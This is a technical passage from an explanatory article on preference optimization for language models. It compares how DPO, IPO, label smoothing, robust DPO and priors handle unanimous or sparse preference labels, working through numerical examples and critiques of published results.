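| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 92 | 13.8 | 1.8 |

With equal reference probabilities, the loser's share falls to 1% when h reaches 4.6. This happens at a t of about 100 for β = 0.1 or β = 1, but about 10¹⁸ for β = 10. Under plain gradient descent, a high β would therefore keep the loser's share above 1% for longer than anyone could train, although the share approaches the same limit for every β.

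This protection is less reassuring because developers often choose a β near 0.1, where it is weak, and tend to use Adam, which slows down less than plain gradient descent. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' small experiments with Adam, DPO reached a deterministic policy at every β they tried.

### Why a separate reward model can help

A separately trained reward model has the same infinite optimum. Proposition 4 of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proves that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the preferences. But the proof assumes that some set of rewards minimizes the loss, which they explain excludes cases where the best rewards are infinite. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) defines its DPO estimate under a similar assumption, that the loss on the data attains its minimum. If each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to rank every pair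 correctly, the assumption fails, so Proposition 4 doesn't show that the two methods agree.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles unanimous preferences better in practice because its reward models are underfitted. Developers regularize the reward model or stop training it before its reward gaps become very large. The second stage of RLHF then weighs the KL penalty against a finite gap. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

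Stopping early can protect DPO as well. A DPO run that stopped when its implicit reward gap βh reached 4.6 would raise the winner's odds exactly as much as RLHF with a reward gap of 4.6. But a separate reward model lets the developer stop reward training without also cutting policy training short. DPO doesn't allow this because the same steps train both the implicit reward and the policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as extra regularization for DPO. Fisch and colleagues point out a drawback. In the bag-of-words model, the preferred responses in near-identical pairs degrade fastest, so a run short enough to prevent this underfits pairs whose responses differ more. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes early stopping and lower learning rates as ad hoc.

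A finite gap can still be far too large. Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy to match the scores of an explicit reward model, and they note that any real-valued reward rules out probabilities of exactly zero. But a reward model with a gap of 46 would leave the loser a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰ at β = 1, which is no different from zero in practice. Only a reward gap of reasonable size protects the policy, and the developer can't determine that size from unanimous labels.

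### Where the fault lies

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues blame the assumption that Bradley–Terry rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences, but the gap can be infinite even when that assumption is exactly true. This happens, for example, when the true probability is 0.8 and the pair has only one label. In the unanimous cycle, the assumption is false and the gaps are finite.

The shape of the logistic curve matters more than whether the preferences fit it. If the curve reached 1 at some finite gap, that gap would fit a unanimous pair perfectly. If this diagnosis is right, changing the curve should help even with unlimited labels.

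The cause may also be maximum likelihood without regularization. If so, it should be enough to keep the Bradley–Terry model and add a penalty on large rewards. Or the cause may be too few labels, in which case collecting more should help, but only for pairs on which raters sometimes disagree.

| Change | True probability 0.8, one label so far | True probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels per pair | The gap approaches 1.39 | The gap stays infinite |
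| Add a fixed penalty on large rewards | The gap is finite, and the penalty sets its size | The gap is finite but grows as labels accumulate |
| Use a curve that reaches 1 at a finite gap | The gap is finite, but no smaller than for a deterministic preference | The gap is finite |

Each of the three predictions holds in its own case, but only adding more labels can recover the true gap. The other two changes produce a finite gap whose size depends on the penalty or curve the developer chooses.

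For ordinary human comparisons, scarce labels are probably the main cause of unanimity, since most people's preferences between two reasonable answers are not deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which raters liked 100 responses equally. DPO's policy approached the correct uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew.

Nath and colleagues add that pairs near a tie cause trouble for DPO. They found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They attribute the trouble to the Bradley–Terry model, which they say cannot capture such preferences perfectly. But the model represents an even split exactly, with a gap of zero. Scarce labels are a better explanation, because a tied pair with only one label gets an infinite fitted gap.

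DPO can also fail when every gap is finite. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume unlimited preference data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

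Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ to make it more likely. But raising θ also makes the second response, which is the best one, less likely. At β = 10, if the other comparisons are rare enough to ignore, the second response's probability falls from 33% to 30% and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the same one-parameter policy would lower θ, because that raises expected reward.

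Here the policy is too inflexible to express the true rewards, so DPO's result depends on which pairs the raters happened to compare. Keeping the gaps finite would not fix this.

### When the loser should get no probability

If every rater prefers y, a policy that never produces y′ disappoints nobody. Nobody would miss the version without the comma, and no patient should get the dangerous diagnosis. This defence of the infinite gap is ordinal, because it relies only on the order of the two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves call the policy that always picks the winner the "deterministic optimal policy" when they describe the limit of very small β. They object that DPO leads to this policy at every β, even if the developer chose a large β to prevent it.

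The defence is harder to apply when the true preference probability is 0.8 and the pair has only one label, which is unanimous by default. Suppose the reference gives each response half the probability, and compare it with a policy that always produces the response labelled as preferred. That is the better response 80% of the time. Averaged over many such pairs, a random rater would prefer the policy's response with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% for the reference. So if the developer cares only about how many raters approve, trusting a single label is better than not training.

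The penalized objective can give the opposite answer. In the table, the worse response has a reward of 0 and the better one has a reward of 1.39. The values shown are after subtracting the KL penalty.

| Policy | Average score at β = 1 | Average score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, half each | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trusts the single label | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| Best policy for the true gap | 0.92 | 1.32 |

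Trusting the label is worse than keeping the reference policy at β = 1, but much better at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the true gap gives the worse response a probability of only about one in a million, so an infinite gap changes almost nothing when the label is right. Trusting the label falls short of that policy because 20% of labels name the wrong response.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' criticism therefore matters most to developers who want to stay close to the reference model. Those who set β near 0.1 have already accepted that the loser's probability will fall almost to zero, and they should worry mainly about wrong labels. A defender of the infinite gap still has to answer Rafailov and colleagues' argument that the penalty guards against unreliable rewards and collapse into a single answer. The defence also justifies only giving the loser zero probability. Under Fisch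 and colleagues' corollary, the probability taken from the loser may go to text that no rater has seen.

### A low loss with the wrong preference

Yang and colleagues criticize DPO for a different reason, which is that its loss can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response. The loss measures improvement over the reference, so a policy that starts with a strong preference for the rejected response can improve a great deal and still prefer it. In the earlier example, where the reference gives the rejected response 99.9%, raising h to 4.6 at β = 1 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.01 but leaves the chosen response at about 9%. The gradient is by then so small that reaching even odds takes about ten times as much training as reaching 9%.

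Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the reference policy's log-odds for the winner exceed −Δ/β for every pair, where Δ is the true reward gap. The best RLHF policy favours the winner of a pair exactly when that pair meets this condition. They report that 45.5% of pairs violated it in a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

The proof doesn't support the "only if" part. It takes the best RLHF policy for a pair that violates the condition, shifts some probability from the loser to the winner, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But because the loss in the proof counts only records in which the winner won, the same shift would lower it for any pair, whether or not the condition holds. If the data also contained dissenting records in the true proportion, the two kinds would balance at h = Δ/β, and DPO would agree with RLHF whatever the reference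 policy. The disagreement in the proof therefore comes from the infinite gap. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues note that DPO's optimum sends the winner's log-odds to infinity.

They also acknowledge that when their condition fails, the best RLHF policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They regard this as less serious because the policy is the correct solution to RLHF's stated objective, and the developer can respond by lowering β or improving the reward model. A DPO loss curve doesn't reveal this kind of failure, but a developer could detect it by also tracking the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one during training.

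For a unanimous pair, a long enough training run would push h past any starting disadvantage, so the problem Yang and colleagues describe arises when training ends too soon. Early stopping keeps some probability for the loser when the reference was neutral, but it has a second drawback, which is that it can leave the loser with most of the probability if the reference strongly favoured the loser.

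## Identity preference optimization

The DPO loss on a unanimous pair has no minimum at any finite reward gap, so with early stopping the result depends on the length of the run. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss does have such a minimum. IPO replaces the logit in their general objective with the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so a preference probability of 1 maps to 1 instead of infinity.

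### From log-odds to win rates

With the identity function, the reward of a response is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. Call this average the win rate, g(y). IPO maximizes

(average of g(y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each rater now counts equally. With a thousand raters, winning over one more adds 0.001 to a preference probability, whether that rater is the 501st or the 1,000th.

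This is the RLHF objective with g in place of r, so the best log-ratio gap between two responses is

h = (g(y) − g(y′))/β.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/β.

Suppose there are only two responses, y and y′, y always beats y′, and the reference policy and μ each give both responses probability 1/2. An opponent drawn from μ is y itself half the time, and y beats itself with probability 1/2, so the win rate of y is 3/4. The win rate of y′ is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so h = 1/(2β) and y gets probability σ(1/(2β)).

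| β | Winner's probability under IPO | Winner's probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1 |

The KL penalty works again because the possible gain is limited. Dropping y′ would raise the average win rate from 0.5 to 0.75 and incur a penalty of 0.69β, so for any β above 0.36, dropping it is worse than not training. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that as β rises from zero, IPO's best policy moves from always giving the top response to matching the reference. This holds even with one label per pair, where DPO's best policy ignores the reference at every β.

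IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, since a win rate exists for any set of preferences. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" for this reason. In the unanimous cycle, every response has a win rate of 0.5, so the best policy is the reference policy.

### The loss for recorded comparisons

A developer could estimate the win rates and then run reinforcement learning on them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid both steps by turning the formula for h into a regression. The best policy satisfies h = (g(y) − g(y′))/β for every pair, so it minimizes the average, over pairs drawn from μ, of

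[h − (g(y) − g(y′))/β]².

They prove that this minimum is unique if μ and the reference policy give nonzero probability to the same responses. The loss is a quadratic function of the policy's scores (its log-probabilities before rescaling), so it has no other minimum where training could get stuck.

The win rates in this expression are unknown. But the developer can replace their difference with the recorded outcome I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if y lost:

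[h − I/β]².

The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs. For a single pair, their targets differ, because the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, while the other target is a difference between two win rates. If we define u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), then h = u(y) − u(y′). When we expand the two squares, the h² terms are identical and the squared targets don't depend on the policy, so we only need to compare the products of h and its target.

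- With I as the target, u(y) is multiplied on average by y's win rate, g(y), and u(y′) by the chance that y′ lost, 1 − g(y′). Both responses come from μ, so the total is the average of u(y) · (2g(y) − 1).
- With g(y) − g(y′) as the target, the total is twice the average of u(y)g(y), minus twice the average of u times the average of g. The average win rate is 1/2, so this is again the average of u(y) · (2g(y) − 1).

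Preference datasets list a winner and a loser, so it might seem that I is always 1 and the target is always 1/β. However, a record that y beat y′ is also a record that y′ lost to y, and pairs drawn from μ come in both orders. Taken in the first order, the record contributes (h − 1/β)². Taken in the second, h changes sign and I is 0, so it contributes h². The average of the two is

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

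The last term is a constant. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

The target of 1/(2β) is halfway between the 1/β of a win and the 0 of a loss. Training can now settle at a finite h. If h is the only trained parameter, gradient descent moves it along h = (1 − e^(−2t))/(2β), where t is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. By t = 3, h is within 0.3% of the target, and if it overshoots, gradient descent moves it back.

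Published versions of the loss differ by a constant factor. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the unscaled loss by β, and the survey multiplies it by β², writing it as (βh − ½)². The minimum stays the same, but at β = 0.1 the first gradient is 10 in the unscaled version, 1 in theirs and 0.1 in the survey's. With plain gradient descent, a step size that suits one version could be a hundred times too large or too small for another. Adam largely cancels these constant factors.

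The derivation assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The OLMo 3 pairs violate this assumption because their winners come from one model and their losers from another. The loss still has a finite target for each pair, but the fitted policy needn't maximize the win rate.

### The same pair under IPO and DPO

Suppose raters compare two responses many times and the first response wins a share p of the comparisons. The IPO loss pulls h towards 1/(2β) on the wins and towards −1/(2β) on the losses, so it is lowest when h equals their weighted average, (p − 0.5)/β. The DPO loss is lowest when h equals logit(p)/β.

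| Share of wins p | h under IPO | h under DPO | Winner's probability at β = 1, IPO | Winner's probability at β = 1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10/β | 0.41/β | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.40/β | 2.20/β | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.49/β | 4.60/β | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50/β | infinite | 0.62 | 1 |

The last two columns assume equal reference probabilities. Under IPO, the last dissenting rater has no special influence, because going from 99 to 100 wins out of 100 raises h by 0.01/β, the same as going from 50 to 51.

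IPO moves the policy less than DPO in every row, including those where DPO's gap is finite. Part of this difference comes from the units of β. DPO's β weights movement away from the reference against the logit of the win probability p, while IPO's weights it against p itself. Near an even split, logit(p) is about 4(p − 0.5), so IPO at a given β behaves like DPO at four times that β. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO can keep the same effect on close pairs by dividing β by four. Comparing the two methods at equal β overstates how much IPO's finite target reduces movement.

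The finite target helps with wrong labels only if β is large enough. In the earlier example of a pair with a true probability of 0.8 and a single label, IPO's policy at β = 1 scores 0.76 on the RLHF objective with the true rewards. This is higher than the scores of the reference policy (0.69) and a policy that always chooses the labelled winner (0.42). At β = 0.1, IPO gives the labelled winner a probability of 99.3% and scores 1.04, the same as always choosing it.

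### Simulations with a few responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems, where a policy chooses from a short list of responses without a prompt. In the smallest problems, the policy had three responses, a, b and c, with a separate score for each. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, using batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

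One dataset contained a strict ranking in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β tested, while IPO kept some probability on b and c when β was large. This agrees with the theory, since the IPO loss on these three records is lowest when a's score exceeds b's by 1/(3β) and b's exceeds c's by the same amount. With a uniform reference, the probability of a is then 0.96 at β = 0.1, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.36 at β = 5.

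Strict rankings like this are common when labels are scarce. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which six are strict rankings and two are cycles. If raters had no preference among the responses, one label per pair would still lead DPO to a deterministic policy 75% of the time.

A second result doesn't match the dataset given for it. The dataset has two records, a over b and b over a, and the paper states that nobody compared a with c. The paper reports that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it gradually as β fell. But neither loss contains c's score, so the gradient with respect to that score is always zero. The two records also cancel, so both losses are already at their minimum at the uniform starting policy. Random batches would move a and b apart slightly, but c's probability would stay close to one third when β is 0.1 or above.

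The reported curves must therefore come from other data. Adding one record in which a beat c would produce the behaviour the paper describes. DPO would then send c's probability to zero at every β, while IPO would leave it at 31% for β = 5, 23% for β = 1 and 0.3% for β = 0.1.

Another experiment used four responses with the preference probabilities below. Each row shows how often that response beats the others.

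| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| b | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| d | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO chose response d, which beats all the others, while DPO chose response a. They attribute DPO's choice to a's 99% win rate against b, which the logit magnifies.

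An exact calculation doesn't support this if all pairs are equally common in the data. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A higher reward means a higher predicted total, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their actual totals, and d comes first. The fitted rewards are −0.02, −0.54, −0.28 and 0.83. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, DPO would give d 99.98% of the probability and IPO would give it 78%. Averaging the logits directly also favours d, by 0.82 to 0.60.

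DPO could choose a if the data contained far more comparisons of a with b than of any other pair. In the extreme case, a's fitted reward would exceed d's by about 0.26. The preference probabilities alone don't produce the result, but the paper doesn't say how the pairs were sampled, so such an imbalance may explain it.

By the same reasoning, DPO's fitted rewards and IPO's win rates rank the responses in the same order whenever both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. The two methods then differ only in how far apart they place the responses. The order depends on the opponents, though. If b made up more than 58% of the responses drawn from μ, a would have a higher win rate than d, and both methods would favour a. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study such effects because IPO's best policy is an explicit function of the preference probabilities, μ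 and the reference. The survey describes an online version of IPO that is equivalent to Nash-MD. Nash-MD is a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats on average, so its result doesn't depend on a fixed set of opponents.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran larger simulations in which raters were indifferent among all responses, so the correct policy was the uniform reference. With 1,000 responses and 1,000 random comparisons, about 23% of the responses appear only as winners, 23% only as losers and 14% not at all. DPO reduced the probability of some of the losers to e^(−57), or about 2 in 10²⁵. IPO stayed close to uniform when β was large but, like DPO, ended up far from it when β was low. In the earlier 100-response case, with between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, IPO approached the uniform policy with a fraction of the data DPO needed.

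These simulations confirm that β controls IPO's policy on sparse data and barely affects DPO's. They are weaker evidence that IPO learns better, because the correct answer was the reference policy, and any method that stayed closer to it would have done well.

Hu and colleagues reran the three-response problem with preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and correspond to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO converged to always choosing the top response. The win rates of the top two responses differ by about 0.15, so IPO's target for h is about 15,000 at this β. A finite target keeps the policy from collapsing onto one response only if β is large enough to keep the target moderate.

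### Responses that nobody compared

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on h. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves. Both responses can therefore become very unlikely, as they can under DPO.

The uniqueness theorem rules this out only if the comparisons cover every response that the reference can produce. Two recorded responses to a prompt fall far short of that. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the comparisons leave out some responses, a policy can minimize the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference. In its example, raters compare only two of three responses, so the third response's probability does not affect the loss. If the reference almost never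 produces that response, the divergence can be very large.

IPO does limit how far shared parameters can move the policy in this direction. In the earlier bag-of-words example, DPO at β = 0.1 eventually gave "safe safe safe safe" nearly all the probability. IPO at the same β stops at h = 5, where the winner is about 12 times as likely as it was at the start and "safe safe safe safe" has a probability of only about 2 in 10⁸. At β = 0.025, however, the target is h = 20, where "safe safe safe safe" already has a probability of 84%.

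### One target for every pair

The most common objection to IPO is that every pair with a single label gets the same target. A pair that differs only by a comma and a pair in which one response gives a dangerous diagnosis both get 1/(2β). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes the effect by comparing this target with the true reward gap. IPO trains the implicit reward gap βh towards 1/2, which is the Bradley–Terry gap for a 62% preference. The target is therefore too large for pairs with a weaker true preference and too small for pairs with a stronger one. It is 2.5 times the true gap for a pair at 55% and about a ninth of the true gap for a pair at 99%.

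These figures assume that both methods use the same β. If the developer divides IPO's β by four, which is needed to match the methods on close pairs, the boundary between "too far" and "too little" moves from 62% to 88%. The figures also assume that the logit is the right measure of a preference, but IPO is designed around a different measure. By that measure, the ideal value of h for a 99% pair is 0.49/β, so a target of 0.5/β is almost exactly right. The overshoot on close pairs is larger, because the ideal value for a 55% pair is 0.05/β, a tenth of the target.

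But 45% of the labels on such pairs point the other way and have a target of −0.5/β. Averaged over all the labels, the target is 0.05/β, which is the ideal value, so a single label gives IPO a noisy target that is right on average. DPO's best value for a single label is plus or minus infinity, and these values have no meaningful average.

The noise cancels only if the model treats similar pairs alike. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, show how this works when the policy's scores are weighted sums of features and the reference is uniform. IPO is then ordinary linear regression, with the constant 1/(2β) as the outcome and the differences in features between winner and loser as the inputs. (Their own method also gives different groups of raters different weights.)

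For example, suppose the only feature is whether a response is the longer of the two, and the longer response wins 60% of the pairs. The fitted h in favour of the longer response is 0.1/β, although no single record had that target. Pairs whose features differ by different amounts can also get different values of h. A model flexible enough to fit every record separately loses the benefit of averaging across records and gives every pair h = 1/(2β).

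Defenders of the uniform target can reply that the labels give no basis for setting different targets. If the comma and the diagnosis have one record each, the records differ only in their text, so a rule that set a larger target for the diagnosis would need information beyond the labels. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, so the developer usually can't see how many raters disagreed. The full vote wouldn't always help either, since both pairs could be unanimous and a win share may not measure how much people care.

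Proposals for varying the target between pairs use other information. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests finer human ratings or scores from a language model judge. Fisch and colleagues use an explicit reward model, which can supply a different target for each pair, again with a squared loss. Rho also trains a reward model first, then uses its reward gaps to weight each pair.

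A reward model trained on the same binary labels can pool similar pairs to estimate how often a certain kind of response wins. But its reward gaps can grow without bound, and targets based on them then have the same problem that IPO was meant to solve.

### When the reference already has a ranking

IPO trains the policy to increase the winner's log-odds relative to the reference policy, so the final ranking also depends on the reference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the reference's log-odds for the winner are below −1/(2β), a policy with an IPO loss of zero still ranks the loser higher. In the earlier example, where the reference gave the loser 99.9%, IPO at β = 0.1 raises the winner only to 13%. Ranking the winner higher would require a β below about 0.07.

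One suggestion is to set a separate target for each pair, based on the reference policy's log-odds. The developer can compute those log-odds without asking any rater, so this target requires no missing information. But it would move the policy furthest where it disagrees most with the reference, and the KL penalty exists to discourage that.

Hu and colleagues raise the opposite problem, in which the reference already matches the raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer a response 90% of the time and the reference gives it 90% of the probability. At β = 1, IPO raises it to 93% and DPO to 99%. Hu and colleagues prove that, in a broad family of losses that includes both methods, any loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor also moves it away from the raters' proportions on prompts where the reference matches them. This is a defect only if the policy is supposed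 to reproduce those proportions. A developer who wants the model to give the preferred response as often as possible would welcome the increase from 90% to 93%.

Reference models often rank the rejected response above the preferred one. On the test set of a widely used dataset of helpful and harmless answers, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 46% of pairs. Preferred responses are usually longer, and a longer text tends to have a lower total probability because its probability is a product of more factors. Correcting for length raised the figure to 51%. A policy can therefore rank a long preferred response below a short rejected one without favouring the rejected response's content, and a target large enough to reverse every such ranking would partly reward length.

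## Other ways to keep the gap finite

IPO gives every pair the same finite target. Other remedies set the size of the gap differently, and they can be compared on a pair of responses where one wins all n comparisons. For methods that train the policy directly, the reward gap Δ is the implicit one, βh. Maximum likelihood makes Δ infinite for every n, so a remedy must set a finite gap using a constant the developer chooses, the number of labels, or another model's estimate. Several well-known corrections for unreliable labels still leave the gap infinite.

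### Label smoothing

Label smoothing counts every win as a small fraction ε of a loss, as if a few raters had disagreed:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

The second term rises as the gap widens, and the total is lowest where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. The gap is then log((1 − ε)/ε), so the developer sets its size by choosing ε. At ε = 0.1, the gap is 2.20. It is the same regardless of the number of wins, because the fictitious losses grow in proportion to the real wins.

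Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the DPO version of this loss to Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO in 2023. They also show that conservative DPO subtracts ε from σ(−βh), the gradient factor that sets how strongly ordinary DPO pushes h upwards. The push therefore stops when σ(−βh) falls to ε, and reverses if h rises further.

A finite reward gap can still produce an extreme policy. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser are 9 to 1 at β = 1, but about 3.5 billion to 1 (9¹⁰) at β = 0.1. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO's target can also be written as a smoothed label. Label smoothing with ε = 0.38 would give a unanimous pair the same gap as IPO.

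Smoothing also shrinks gaps that were already accurate. If a response wins 80% of a thousand comparisons, the smoothed share at ε = 0.1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The fitted gap is 1.05 instead of 1.39, and collecting more labels would not correct this error.

### Rater error inside the likelihood

A developer who believes that some labels are wrong could also put this belief into the preference model itself. In their 2017 work on training agents from pairs of clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random answers favour each side equally often, so the probability of a recorded win becomes

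P = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(Δ).

P stays below 0.95 and approaches it only as the gap goes to infinity. A run of n wins is most probable when P is as high as possible, so the gap still diverges. It now also diverges when raters disagree, provided the winner's share is at least 95%. For a smaller share p, the best-fitting gap satisfies σ(Δ) = (p − 0.05)/0.9.

The table compares this with label smoothing at ε = 0.05. Both methods assume that 5% of labels are wrong.

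| Share of wins | Ordinary gap | Gap with label smoothing | Gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 0.94 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 4.49 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.25 | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | 2.94 | infinite |

Label smoothing adds artificial disagreement to the preference data, which moves every reward gap towards zero. The error model has the opposite effect because it treats some of the recorded disagreement as mistakes. A unanimous pair has no recorded disagreement, so the error model leaves its gap unbounded.

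Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the error model's loss. At ε = 0.1 and a gap of 10, the smoothed loss is 1.00 and the error model's loss is 0.11. The smoothed loss rises at large gaps, so it has a minimum at a finite gap, while the error model's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

The error model still limits the effect of wrong labels. Under the ordinary logistic loss, a record that contradicts a large gap adds about Δ to the loss, so one mistaken label can greatly reduce a well-supported gap. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, no record can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

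*RE-PO*, from 2026, uses expectation-maximization. It repeatedly calculates from the current rewards how likely each label is to be correct, then refits the rewards with these probabilities as labels. In the simplest case, with a fixed error rate of 10% and one unanimous pair, each round adds log 9 to the gap. Starting from zero, the gap is 2.20 after one round, 4.39 after two and 6.59 after three. The first round gives the same gap as label smoothing. Later rounds undo label smoothing's protection against an unbounded gap, because a larger gap raises the estimated probability that the label is correct, and refitting to that probability increases the gap again.

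### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object that label smoothing and the error model both bias the DPO loss, so that its average on noisy labels differs from the loss on clean ones. Their alternative, robust DPO, assumes that random errors flip each label with a known probability ε below one half. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary loss −log σ(Δ). The robust loss subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

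loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean labels. If a response wins a share p of its comparisons, with p between ε and 1 − ε, the gap Δ that minimizes the loss satisfies σ(Δ) = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The error model gives the same gap for the same ε.

For a unanimous pair, the subtraction makes the divergence worse. Because ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, the robust loss on a win simplifies to

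ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1, the robust loss is the ordinary loss minus an eighth of the gap. The ordinary loss approaches zero as the gap grows, so the robust loss falls without limit.

The gradient doesn't shrink to zero either. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the size of the ordinary gradient, so it never falls below 0.125 at ε = 0.1. If the gap is the only parameter being trained, it grows in proportion to training time rather than to the logarithm of training time. The gap is about 14.5 at t = 100, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary loss, and about 1,250 at t = 10,000, compared with 9.2.

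Chowdhury and colleagues regard the stronger push as an advantage. Fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so on average the policy moves in the right direction faster. This works if the policy generalizes across many similar pairs, because the wins and losses among them balance at a finite gap, but there is no such balance if the policy can fit each record separately.

One theoretical guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. Its bound on the estimation error contains a factor of roughly e^G, where G is the largest implicit reward gap the assumption allows. This factor is about 100 for G = 4.6 and about 10,000 for G = 9.2, so the guarantee is informative only if the developer already knows that the gaps are small.

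They suggest the same correction for other losses, and its effect on a unanimous pair depends on the loss. With IPO's squared loss, the correction raises the target for βh from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.625 at ε = 0.1. A developer can therefore correct for flipped labels and keep the gap finite with IPO's loss, but not with the logistic loss alone.

### Priors and penalties

A prior describes which gaps are plausible before anyone has compared the responses. One simple way to build it into the estimate is to give each response a fictitious wins, or pseudo-wins, against the other. Yan's fix for the football season was of this kind. The loser then has a wins instead of none, and the gap is

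Δ = log((n + a)/a).

With a = 1, the gap is 0.69 after one win, 2.40 after ten and 4.62 after a hundred. It grows with the evidence because the number of fictitious wins stays fixed while real ones accumulate. Any bias also disappears in large samples. If a response wins 800 of 1,000 comparisons, the fitted gap is within 0.01 of 1.39, the value without fictitious wins.

The fitted probability at a = 1 is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This probability is the chance that the next rater agrees with the first n if, before any ratings, every true probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After one win, the model predicts that two in three raters would prefer the winner.

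The gap depends only on the ratio n/a, so one win with a = 0.1 gives the same gap as ten wins with a = 1. If every pair in a dataset has one label, the prior gives every pair the same gap, as label smoothing does, and a = 1 has the same effect as ε = 1/3.

A prior suggests a way to choose the constant a, the number of pseudo-wins added to each side. The developer could ask a second rater to label a sample of the pairs and count how often the two agree. If the true probabilities follow the matching beta distribution, two raters agree with probability (1 + a)/(1 + 2a). This is also the fitted probability after one win, so the gap for a single label should be the logit of the agreement rate. Agreement on 75% of pairs would imply a = 0.5 and a gap of 1.10. Unlike single labels, the second labels show how often raters typically disagree, but they don't show which pairs have the larger gaps.

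A squared penalty is another kind of prior. The developer adds λΔ²/2 to the total loss, which corresponds to a normal distribution of gaps around zero with variance 1/λ. The slope of the total is zero when

Δ = (n/λ) · σ(−Δ).

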